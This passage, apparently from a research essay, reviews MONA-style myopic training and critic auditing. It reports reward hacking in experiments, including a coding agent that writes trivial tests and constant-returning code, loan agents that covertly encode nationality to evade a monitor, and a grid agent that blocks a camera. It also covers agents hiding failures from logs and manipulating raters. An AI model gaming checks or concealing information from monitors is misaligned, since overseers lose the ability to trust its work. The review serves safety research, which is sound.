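The third row could describe a critic that developers froze before the tests broke, or a human-labelled critic whose overseer hasn't noticed the fault. The pair ignores a reward that a reward-maximiser would take. We can still call the pair a single agent, but its goal would be the critic's approval instead of the measured reward. In the fourth row nothing in the world has changed, so the one-agent description gives no reason to expect different behaviour. The two-agent description easily predicts the behaviour in both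 rows because it includes the critic's scores.

The last row is less obvious. The critic's utility, as Kenton and colleagues define it, depends only on its error for the action taken. If the actor always chooses quick, wrongly scoring careful at 0.1 doesn't lower the critic's utility. The actor has no reason to try careful, so the mistake persists, and the pair gets a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.9. Each part is doing as well as it can given the other. RL engineers call this the exploration problem and address it by making the actor try actions that currently look bad. Jørgensen and colleagues' model avoids the problem by assuming that the critic is right about every action.

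So the two descriptions don't conflict. The one-agent diagram can be used to predict how an intact pair will react to a change in its environment once the critic has caught up, but predicting the effect of altering the critic requires the two-agent diagram. Work on the critic could therefore still be useful even if the pair is collectively an agent, and the intact pair may be no safer than ordinary RL even if it contains two agents.

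Real critics are never exact, so the one-agent description will fit some actor-critic pairs better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues show how one might measure the fit, using an experiment on voting. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They then shifted citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the original outcome, this cut the error by 95.0% under a scheme that gives citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and by 88.6% when the median vote decided. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. A similar experiment on a trained actor and critic would be more informative than the proof, because it would include the critic's errors.

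Freezing a system can also change how many agents it contains. Kenton and colleagues regard an RL training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They say that the finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer adapts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose rules stay the same whatever happens elsewhere can't together form an agent in a coarser model, except in a trivial sense. These results offer limited reassurance, because an actor that learnt to exploit broken tests before release will go on exploiting them afterwards, whether or not it still counts as an agent. A language model with frozen weights may also well meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion for an agent if it behaves differently after reading that its situation has changed.

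### What the myopic actor can gain by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues' main theoretical safety result for MONA, Theorem 3.1, covers only the actor. It identifies the actor's control incentives, the variables the actor could gain by controlling. When a MONA agent chooses an action $a_i$, it has a control incentive over the state $s_i$ that the action directly affects, the immediate reward $r^I_i$, and the approval $r^A_i$, but over no later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent also has a control incentive over every later state and reward until the episode ends.

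The proof applies the path rule that Christiano doubted. For a diagram with one decision, the rule is exact: there is a control incentive over a variable if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. Under ordinary RL every later reward is a utility, and for any later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

so the agent has an incentive over everything along it. Under MONA the only utilities for this decision are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the paths to them are short:

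$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i, \qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i$$

The action still affects later states and, through them, later rewards, but those rewards don't count in the present decision. When the coding assistant considers hiding failures from the logs, the high score it could later get for a broken patch gives it no incentive to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees little. The actor still has an incentive to manipulate whoever provides the approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will lead to good outcomes. And if developers give a model a "character", that character might pursue reward hacks that RL never encouraged.

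The theorem also doesn't rule out reward hacks that an actor finds by accident. Farquhar and colleagues use the three-step problem with returns of 91 and −91 to show that even a simple link between longer horizons and higher reward needs strong assumptions about the environments an agent will meet. When the horizon spans several steps, rewards beyond it still shape how the actor behaves at later steps, and that behaviour affects the value of its present action. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising for those rewards directly.

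### Where the approval comes from

A more serious difficulty comes from *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, including Sebastian Farquhar, who later led the MONA project. The paper examines an earlier proposal for making content recommenders safe. A recommender rewarded for clicks might push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The proposal was to reward it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. No path in the diagram then runs through the user's changed opinions, so by the path rule, the recommender has no incentive to change them.

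Kenton and colleagues asked how the designers would get the user model. If they fit it to past clicks, as is common, the model depends on how people react to what they are shown. If people started reacting differently, the refitted model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn a different policy. By the definition used for the mouse, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the arrows in the diagram haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path rule can be trusted only when how each non-decision variable works doesn't depend on how any other variable works.

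This bears on Theorem 3.1 because Farquhar and colleagues describe the recommender as a special case of MONA, with the environment's reward removed. Suppose an outcome-trained critic supplies the approval. The diagram stays the same and the theorem still holds for it. But if the later steps of the task start to work differently, the refitted critic will approve of different actions and the actor will learn to take them. The theorem describes only an actor whose scores are held fixed, not the actor and critic together. The diagram leaves out the critic as an agent, much as Christiano's misleading diagram left out the actor. Farquhar and colleagues saw the practical result in one experiment, where multi-step reward hacking returned when they computed approval by playing out the rest of the episode with a frozen model.

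Approval from a human overseer isn't fully independent of later events either. She will approve of a shortcut less if she learns that it corrupts the logs, and more if she learns that it saves time. Her forecasts would be useless if they didn't respond to how the world works. But later events can affect her approval only through what she knows. If the tests for a later step break and she doesn't notice, her approval of the present step stays the same, while a critic refitted to outcomes would start to give higher scores to actions that exploit the fault.

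## Training the critic on human judgement instead of outcomes

When the scores come from a person's forecasts, a myopic actor learns a preparatory step only if that person can see how the step will help. In the bug example, the overseer's low score for tampering was enough to stop the myopic actor, but under ordinary RL a mistaken later score outweighed that low score.

That overseer could see that hiding failures was wrong, but MONA can also avoid hacks that nobody recognises. An overseer who has never thought of a hack will usually see the steps that set it up as a detour and score them below steps that plainly help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine developers training an agent to make money with a computer. The agent discovers phishing, but a basic scanner catches the malicious code in its emails. If the developers then train the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn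 to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach this, even if the overseer has no particular worry about compression, because compressing the code looks no more useful to her than leaving it alone.

The helpful step does have to score higher than the set-up, though. If they tie, training favours neither, and which one the actor takes depends on its existing habits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three environments, giving MONA and ordinary RL the same scores in each. The only difference was that ordinary RL passed rewards from the end of the episode back to the beginning. Language models and programs stood in for the human overseer, so the experiments test whether forecasts work as a training signal, but not whether people can make them.

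### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash gets a short Python problem. It first writes ten tests, each with a sample input and the expected output, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the fraction of these tests that it passes, minus a penalty for length.

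The score for test quality has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Under ordinary RL, an agent could score zero on test quality and still earn more reward overall if easier tests raised its pass rate by more than ten percentage points. It doesn't need to sacrifice its test-quality score, because an easy test can also be correct.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten runs with each method on 649 problems. The model could already program well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA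 agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code, including a solution to the sorting problem that sorted the list.

The length penalty probably made the hack more attractive, because code that sorts a list also passes a test on a sorted list but is longer than the wrong answer. David Lindner told Filan that the team used the penalty to prevent a single-step hack, in which the code lists every test input with its expected output. That hack still occurred sometimes, for some reason more often under ordinary RL.

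Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since they are as correct as any others and easier to write. Lindner thought the scoring model probably favoured fuller tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. This vague preference for good work was enough to guide the myopic agent, but under ordinary RL the later reward overrode it. The team never ran a version that scored correctness alone, so the experiment gives no evidence about a rater who is truly indifferent between good tests and useless ones.

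### Deciding loans without nationality

In the loan task, the agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. A monitor penalises summaries that mention or hint at the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality (English or Welsh) predicts the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. The agent earns 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while one that uses it can reach 1.

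They did five training runs with each method. The ordinary RL agents scored above 0.4 while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, so the summaries must have conveyed nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality in each application, and the agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

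The approval contributed little here. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's score and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary RL agent still concealed it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. The agent also received no reward for writing an informative summary. Lindner explains the MONA agents' good decisions by noting that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat almost everything relevant. The task is good evidence that cutting off later credit can stop two-step concealment, but it hardly tests whether approval can guide long tasks.

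Filan also pointed out that a MONA agent still gains in the second step by exploiting any trace of nationality that the summary happens to contain. Lindner agreed that stronger training might lead the agent to do this.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in Camera Dropbox, the grid where an agent can block a camera and score twice. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when the camera sees a box fall in, or after 50 moves. For approval, they used the expected future reward of a policy they had trained to push in exactly one box. Blocking the camera earns no extra approval because that policy would never push in a second box.

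The experiment varied how many steps of reward the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. The agent never learnt to block the camera when it optimised one step, but at longer horizons it began to block it, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from all of them. When blocking the camera took three boxes instead of one, the agent started cheating only at longer horizons. Nobody will know how long the shortest hack is in a real task, so developers would have to guess conservatively.

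Random noise in the approval made the fully myopic agent less competent, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for it. Lindner estimated that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps worked. However, very noisy approval was worse for safety than no approval, because random errors sometimes favoured the hack.

In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always cheated, and the policy unlearned the cheating in all three trials. This matters because an agent that didn't start out cheating might avoid a hack only because it never came across it.

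The team also built an auction game in which two agents could collude to keep prices down. Ordinary RL agents explored collusion but never settled on it, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Playing out the rest of the task

The most informative experiment changed only the source of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues returned to the loan task, had a frozen model make the decision after each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Multi-step reward hacking came back, even though the actor was still myopic and couldn't coordinate its behaviour across steps. The actor learnt to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality, and changing only the nationality again changed the results.

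A theorem from the same paper explains why. A myopic actor trained on an expert's values earns at least as much reward as the expert. Here the expert was the frozen model and the reward favoured discrimination, so the actor earned more reward than the expert by discriminating more effectively.

But playing the task out doesn't always bring hacking back. The approval in Camera Dropbox was also the expected reward of a fixed policy, and it was safe because that policy would never have exploited a blocked camera. The frozen loan model, by contrast, did respond to what the summaries conveyed. So when approval depends on how another agent would finish the task, its safety depends on whether that agent would carry out the hack.

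### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves of actions that would help her. The actor then learns only steps that she would know how to follow up.
2. She estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. This allows more strategies, because judging a plan is easier than devising and carrying out one.
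3. She passes the question to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without saying why. She would then approve a summary that she didn't understand.
4. She finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward she gets. This blocks hacks that she would almost never complete, but the agent can gain by nudging her into completing one unawares.
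5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and she judges the results. A perfect simulator gives much the same incentives as ordinary RL. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features that it leaves out.
6. She lets the episode play out in the real environment and does the same calculation as ordinary RL. This has no safety benefit.

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and the coding and loan experiments used this kind of approval. The overseer doesn't have to be quick, since she can score actions during offline training. She could also ask the agent to explain each action before she scores it. An explanation might help her see further ahead, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead her within a single step.

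Filan pointed out that an overseer with partial foresight is dangerous if they foresee that an action leads to a high reward but not that the reward comes from cheating. An overseer who foresees neither won't approve of the action, and nor will one who foresees both. Lindner thought partial foresight of this kind unlikely in a person, but accepted that a prediction market might produce it.

Filan then gave an example that doesn't involve a market. An AI might set up a company or write another optimising program. The overseer can check what goal the AI has given it and correctly predict that it will meet that goal, but she can't foresee how. If she approves because of the goal, she is basing her approval on the outcome. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and had no general answer. It seems a more serious problem than prediction markets, because delegation is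 so common in long tasks.

### Learning the approval from examples

Heath began testing this range of approval methods in Camera Dropbox. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary RL ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the intended task 7.7%. With exact approval, MONA never cheated.

Exact approval isn't available outside a toy problem, so Heath also trained critics on 512 or 2,048 examples, with horizons of one and four steps. Frequent cheating did not return with any of these critics, but Heath ran most configurations only once, and every run was short. The best run, with 11.9% intended behaviour, had an average true return of −0.363. An agent that wanders for all 50 moves without scoring gets −0.5, so this one probably achieved nothing in most episodes. Heath acknowledges that the critic may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, including how to cheat.

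A longer run would still leave a problem with the critic's design. It consists of two classifiers, and its score for an action is

$$P(\text{intended behaviour}) - P(\text{cheating})$$

Training the second classifier requires examples that someone has labelled as cheating, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work against hacks nobody has noticed. Although a critic trained on labelled hacks can be useful, an experiment with one tests only whether known cheating can be discouraged. A better test would train the critic only on forecasts of progress by people or models that had never seen the camera trick, then train the actor long enough to find the trick.

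### Are errors in approval less dangerous than errors in reward?

In 2020 Rohin Shah replied to Richard Ngo's arguments against myopic training. He agreed that myopic training needn't produce short-sighted thinking, and that anyone who could give perfect approval could also give perfect rewards. But people make mistakes, and he argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic policy the best one, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Suppose an agent gets points for collecting berries. Over a long enough horizon, it can collect more by acquiring resources and preventing anyone from switching it off, and the same is true for almost any simple goal. A myopic agent learns to do these things only if the overseer approves of them. Shah also cited an agent that drove in circles in a boat-racing game because circling scored well, which a person judging its actions wouldn't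 have approved of.

Ngo answered that an overseer who approves of actions because she expects them to lead to more berries will also approve of acquiring resources. She might disapprove of an attempt to seize power, but a reward designer who noticed the attempt could penalise it too. He argued that most possible approval functions are harmless, but that the harmless ones don't produce the work people want.

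Ngo's main example was an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The propaganda in her prediction sways her, so she scores the paragraph a little higher and reinforces the plan. If she can't predict the book in enough detail to be swayed, Ngo doubted that she could judge any other plan that depends on such detail.

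Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned how often this would lead to anything dangerous. He argued that many roughly independent judgements would have to fit together to reward a dangerous policy. If a hack needs five preparatory steps and the overseer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring each, she favours all five once in 100,000 times. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't independent, because the overseer bases all of them on the same forecast. If a single false belief makes all five steps look good, and she has a 10% chance of holding it, she favours all five 10% of the time.

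MONA's later experiments partly support each side. The noise in Camera Dropbox was random, like the errors in Turner's argument, and moderate amounts did little harm. Lindner told Filan that this was a fairly benign kind of error and that systematic bias could be more of a problem. He didn't expect people's biases to favour preparations for a hack, but he considered the question open. The frozen-model experiment supports Ngo's worry about accurate forecasts, because the approval predicted the measured reward well and therefore rewarded hacking. It doesn't show that human forecasts have the same fault, because people can also object to how a plan reaches its result, which the frozen model's reward didn't take into account.

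Shah thought the disagreement depended on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. He believed they usually can. He noted that most people reject killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and do so without first working out what would follow. Ngo thought that people naturally judge by outcomes, and that supervising an agent with new strategies would force them to. Shah agreed that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped the overseer could stay ahead of the agent, for instance by having AI systems help her or argue both sides of a question in front of her. Coding may be an intermediate case, since an experienced engineer can recognise careless testing without predicting which bug it will let through, but may need to predict outcomes to judge an unfamiliar design.

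### Scoring an action against the alternatives

Shah also argued that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards, and pointed to experiments in which people trained agents by giving feedback. Farquhar and colleagues summarise three papers from this research. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback often contains foresight (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that this feedback can be modelled as an advantage function (*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, 2024). Knox and Stone studied learners that optimise such feedback myopically (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2012).

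An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the policy would usually do in the same state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This already accounts for future consequences, so a myopic actor can use it directly. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't affect which action the actor chooses, because $V(s)$ is the same for every action in that state.

For ordinary RL, however, the subtraction can remove the incentive to hack. Suppose the overseer rates every action as $M(s,a)$, and each action's reward is how far its rating falls below the best one available:

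$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \max_{a'} M(s,a')$$

The top-rated action gets a reward of 0 and any worse action gets a negative reward. An agent that adds up these rewards can get a total of at most 0, and only by always taking a top-rated action. No later reward can make up for an earlier negative one. In the bug example, the assistant would get -1.5 for tampering with the logs, and then 0 instead of 5 for the broken patch that fooled the overseer. Ngo's conversion has the same effect.

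People may not compare actions this way. If the overseer compares the patch with what she expected before she saw the clean logs, she will be pleasantly surprised and give it a positive score, which brings back the incentive to tamper. Ngo also thought the experiments were weak evidence about advanced agents, because they used tasks where the trainer already knows what the agent should do.

### Step labels in reasoning models

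A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers can reward only the final answer, or they can also score the individual steps, which is called process supervision. Some researchers once used that term to mean much the same thing as MONA, but Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that people who train reasoning models typically use it to mean rewarding each step and still optimising the sum of those rewards.

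The labels may come from people or from an automatic procedure. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues label a step automatically by having a model complete the solution several times from that step and checking how often it reaches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues rule out this method and several other automatic ones as sources of approval because the labels depend on observed outcomes. A step that makes a faulty answer-checker accept the result would get a high label, just as a summary that revealed nationality did in the frozen-model experiment.

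So the source of the labels and the way training passes credit are separate choices, and either can bring hacking back.

| Source of the step's score | Credit for the present step only | Credit summed over the episode |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's judgement of the step | No multi-step hacking in the coding and loan tasks | Hacking in both tasks |
| The outcome of playing the task out | Hacking in the loan task | Not tested, but both routes to hacking are open |

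Human labels alone therefore don't protect a reasoning model. If training adds step scores to a reward for the final answer, the model can get more reward by writing steps that look good and also lead to the rewarded answer by some hidden route. Lindner saw a close parallel with the loan task and wanted the question studied in real reasoning-model training. The MONA experiments don't settle it, because the coding and loan episodes had only two steps and language models did the rating, while the longer Camera Dropbox episodes involved no language model.

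Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, is closer to MONA. It usually optimises a single response for a person's rating, and Lindner considers it basically MONA already. Its known failures are therefore a good guide to the errors human approval would contain. One such failure is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

### Judging with hindsight

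Sycophancy is also the best argument for letting the overseer see results. When a rater has only the answer to go on, a flattering answer can look better than a true one. A user may rate a confident answer highly and discover that it was wrong only after acting on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing raters a simulated outcome before they score the AI's action.

Ngo had made a similar case for hindsight in 2020. When an agent sends an email, a myopic overseer must judge the email at once. Under ordinary RL, an overseer can give the email 0 and reward the agent later if the reply is good. Shah suggested that a myopic overseer could wait until the end of an episode and then score each action separately. Ngo called this semi-myopia and thought it would make the method more competitive, but pointed out that it weakens the protection. If a series of actions manipulates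 the overseer into admiring the final state, she'll approve of every action that led to it.

Farquhar and colleagues also warn that hindsight can reward multi-step hacks, and cite their frozen-model experiment as an example. They recommend combining foresight with other methods that target single-step hacks, such as tools that help overseers check an agent's work.

A simulation is safer than waiting for the real outcome in one respect, because the overseer can judge an action before it affects her. Filan imagined an AI that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical, which leads the overseer to approve of whatever the AI does next. Lindner noted that an overseer who watched a simulation of this while sober would be more sceptical than one who scored it after taking the chemical. Judging in hindsight seems most defensible for single answers, where the main danger is a false first impression and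 the agent has few later steps to prepare for. It is riskier in long tasks, where earlier actions can affect the evidence the overseer sees at the end.

### The cost in capability

An actor that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies whose value she can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments can't show how much useful work would be lost this way, because they deliberately used faulty rewards. In the coding task, the MONA agent did better on the real goal because it earned less of the measured reward. Lindner acknowledged to Filan that the team had looked at situations where the method helps performance.

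Good forecasts are also expensive, and Lindner agreed that collecting them would probably cost more than MONA saves in computation, though he had seen MONA explore more efficiently in some experiments. Early approval steers the agent towards promising first steps, so it spends more of its training exploring what follows from them. Optimising over several steps can recover some of the lost performance, as it did under noisy approval in Camera Dropbox, but it gives the agent more opportunity to find a hack.

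Lindner was still optimistic that such agents could exceed their overseers, because people can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. For example, he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would never have come up with himself. An AI research assistant trained on such judgements might become a better researcher than he is, especially if stronger researchers did the judging.

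Move 37 may show that human approval is less limiting than it first appears. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and that commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it. A top player might therefore have given it a fair score. Other AI innovations in the opening looked bad to people until they had played out about ten more moves.

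Filan suggested directly measuring how much performance is lost through myopic training. Someone could train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgements of positions as the approval signal, and see how far it surpassed the amateur. Go has an undisputed winner and no faulty reward to exploit, so any shortfall against an ordinary Go program would measure that loss.

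## Auditing the critic on its own

A critic's scores need checking wherever they come from, and a separate critic makes this easier because an auditor can query it directly. The auditor describes a state and an action, then reads the score. For example, the state could be a coding assistant with access to a live database, and the action a command that deletes the backups. The auditor can check the score without running the actor or risking the backups. Under myopic optimisation, that score is also the whole training signal for the action, so it shows what training would encourage. In ordinary RL, the auditor would also have to work out which later rewards training passes back to the action.

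Watching the actor is a poor substitute. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a system that has wrongly learnt to rank C above B. While A is available the agent picks it, and its behaviour looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable after release, the agent picks C, the worst of the three. An auditor who asks for all three scores finds the mistake before release. (Queries to the critic can't reveal foresight that the actor has already absorbed.)

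### Choosing cases and comparing rankings

An audit starts with a set of cases. Some can come from logs of the actor's normal work, but the auditor also needs dangerous actions and states that the actor hasn't reached yet, because further training may lead it to them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned function produces inaccurate values when tested on situations far from its training data. Those errors don't matter if the situations can't occur, so the auditor should leave impossible cases out.

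Next, people rank the available actions in each state, and the auditor checks whether the critic ranks them the same way. Rankings are more informative than raw scores here because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value is numerically wrong but still picks the same winner.

Public tests of this kind already exist for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the model passes if it scores the better one higher. High scores can be misleading. *SteerRM* (2026) cites the benchmark RM-Bench, where many reward models fall to nearly random accuracy on hard items that control for style. *UNMASK* (2026) searched another benchmark, RewardBench 2, for surface features that separate good answers from bad. In one of the six subsets, the main features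 of the rejected answers were length and formatting, so a scorer could do well there without evaluating the content. In a subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant.

The same could happen with a critic. If every dangerous command in the test set is long and every safe one is short, a critic that scores long commands lower will pass. The auditor should therefore include pairs that differ only in the part that matters, such as the same patch with and without a line that hides failures.

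### Searching for bad actions with high scores

A fixed test set covers only the mistakes somebody thought of. When there are few enough possible actions, the auditor can try them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models, nine from the top twenty of a public leaderboard, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

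Models with similar training, even from the same developer, ranked the answers very differently. They tended to overvalue common tokens, and a negatively worded question changed which differences they were sensitive to. Some gave very low scores to words for identity groups, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful content. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss all of this. But exhaustive search doesn't scale, since testing every answer of even two tokens from the smaller vocabulary would take about 16 billion queries.

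For longer actions, the auditor can train a second system to do the searching. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used RL to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Above a minimum score from the target, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{target}}(x,y) - \lambda R_{\text{second}}(x,y)$$

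where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\lambda$ usually more than 1. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The high-scoring answers included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues then added around 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the same attack no longer succeeded. Chatbot training against the improved models could run for three times as many steps without visible reward hacking. This is the best evidence here that auditing a scorer can make the system trained on it safer.

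The method looks for disagreements, though, so it will tend to miss faults that both reward models share. Disagreement is also a poor predictor of quality on normal answers. In a simulated test, its correlation with true quality was only −0.05 on those answers, compared with −0.70 on the attacker's.

### Looking inside the scorer

An auditor with access to the critic's internals can look for what drives a score. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features drawn from a large set. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that responds to mathematical symbols. *SAFER* (2025) noted that most earlier work of this kind had studied models that generate text rather than reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so an auditor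 can trace each score to a small number of features.

A readable feature isn't necessarily the cause of a score. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to find features that separate two classes of answers, including one for mathematical symbols, but does not claim that they cause good reasoning. To test this, the auditor has to change the feature or the input and see whether the score changes.

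*RewardExplainer* (2026) works from the inputs. It generated explanations for 50 pairs of scored answers and filtered them by testing altered answers, which left six likely weaknesses, including a preference for padding and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these weaknesses improved three reward models on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy.

### A forecast and a valuation in one number

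These methods are harder to apply to a Q-value than to a reward. A reward for finished work measures how good the work is. A Q-value is a single number that combines such a measure with a forecast of what the action will lead to.

Suppose a coding assistant could skip the slow tests before a release. Engineers think this has a 20% chance of leading to a good result worth 10, and is otherwise worth nothing, so they score it at 2. The critic scores it at 6. That score could come from a 60% chance of the same result, or from a 20% chance with the result valued at 30, and the developers can't tell which from the score alone. They need better data on what happens when people skip tests in the first case, and better judgements of what a release is worth in the second.

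An auditor can distinguish valuation errors from forecasting errors by giving the critic states where the outcome is already known. If it still overvalues the finished release, the error is in its valuation. The designer can also build the critic in parts, as Heath did with separate classifiers for intended behaviour and cheating. The values of those two outcomes were fixed at plus and minus one, so an auditor can check each forecast against what happened.

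A Q-value also assumes that a particular policy will choose the actions that follow. Reproducing a bug is worth 2.7 only if the assistant then fixes it. As the actor changes during training, a score that was correct during the audit can become wrong, even if neither the task nor anyone's values have changed. Human raters also need to know which policy will finish the job, or they may disagree with the critic only because they imagine a different follow-up.

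### When different scores mean the same thing

Before auditors can say how far a critic is from a trusted reference, they need a distance that ignores harmless differences. In this example, three critics score the options for an open bug report:

| Critic | Quick | Prepare | Tamper | Average gap from reference | Myopic actor picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Prepare |
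| Rescaled | 12 | 13 | 10 | 10.8 | Prepare |
| Near miss | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Quick |

The second critic doubles every score and adds 10, which doesn't change the chosen action. The third critic's scores are much closer to the reference scores but lead to a different action.

Rewards have a similar freedom. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. For example, $\Phi$ could be 2 once the assistant has reproduced the bug and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for reproducing the bug rises from 0 to 1.8 and the reward for the fix falls from 3 to 1. The discounted total is still $1.8 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.7$. Shaping moves reward between steps without changing which policies are best.

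Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore shaping and scale. It first puts each reward function in a standard form:

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left[m(s') - \bar m\right]$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving $s$, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. If shaping raises the reward for entering $s'$, it lowers the rewards for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, so the extra terms cancel the shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

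Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved that EPIC can't bound the loss from optimising the wrong reward as a share of the total at stake. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, can use this standard form:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right] - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $S'$ is the state that follows. The first term is the Q-value under a reference policy $\pi$, so the whole expression is the action's advantage. The method then divides out the scale and measures the distance $d$ between the results. If $R_2$ prefers policy $\pi_2$ to $\pi_1$, the loss under the true reward $R_1$ from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

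$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1 - \min_\pi J_1\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound, so a large distance means that $R_2$ really does prefer some policy that is much worse. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

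Skalse and colleagues defined their distance for rewards, but an auditor can adapt it to critics. Under a given policy $\pi$, any table of Q-values gives the exact Q-values for some reward function, and subtracting $\pi$'s average Q-value in each state gives the standard form of that reward. If the bug report is a one-step task and $\pi$ picks each option equally often, the rescaled critic is at distance 0 from the reference and the near miss is at 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2.

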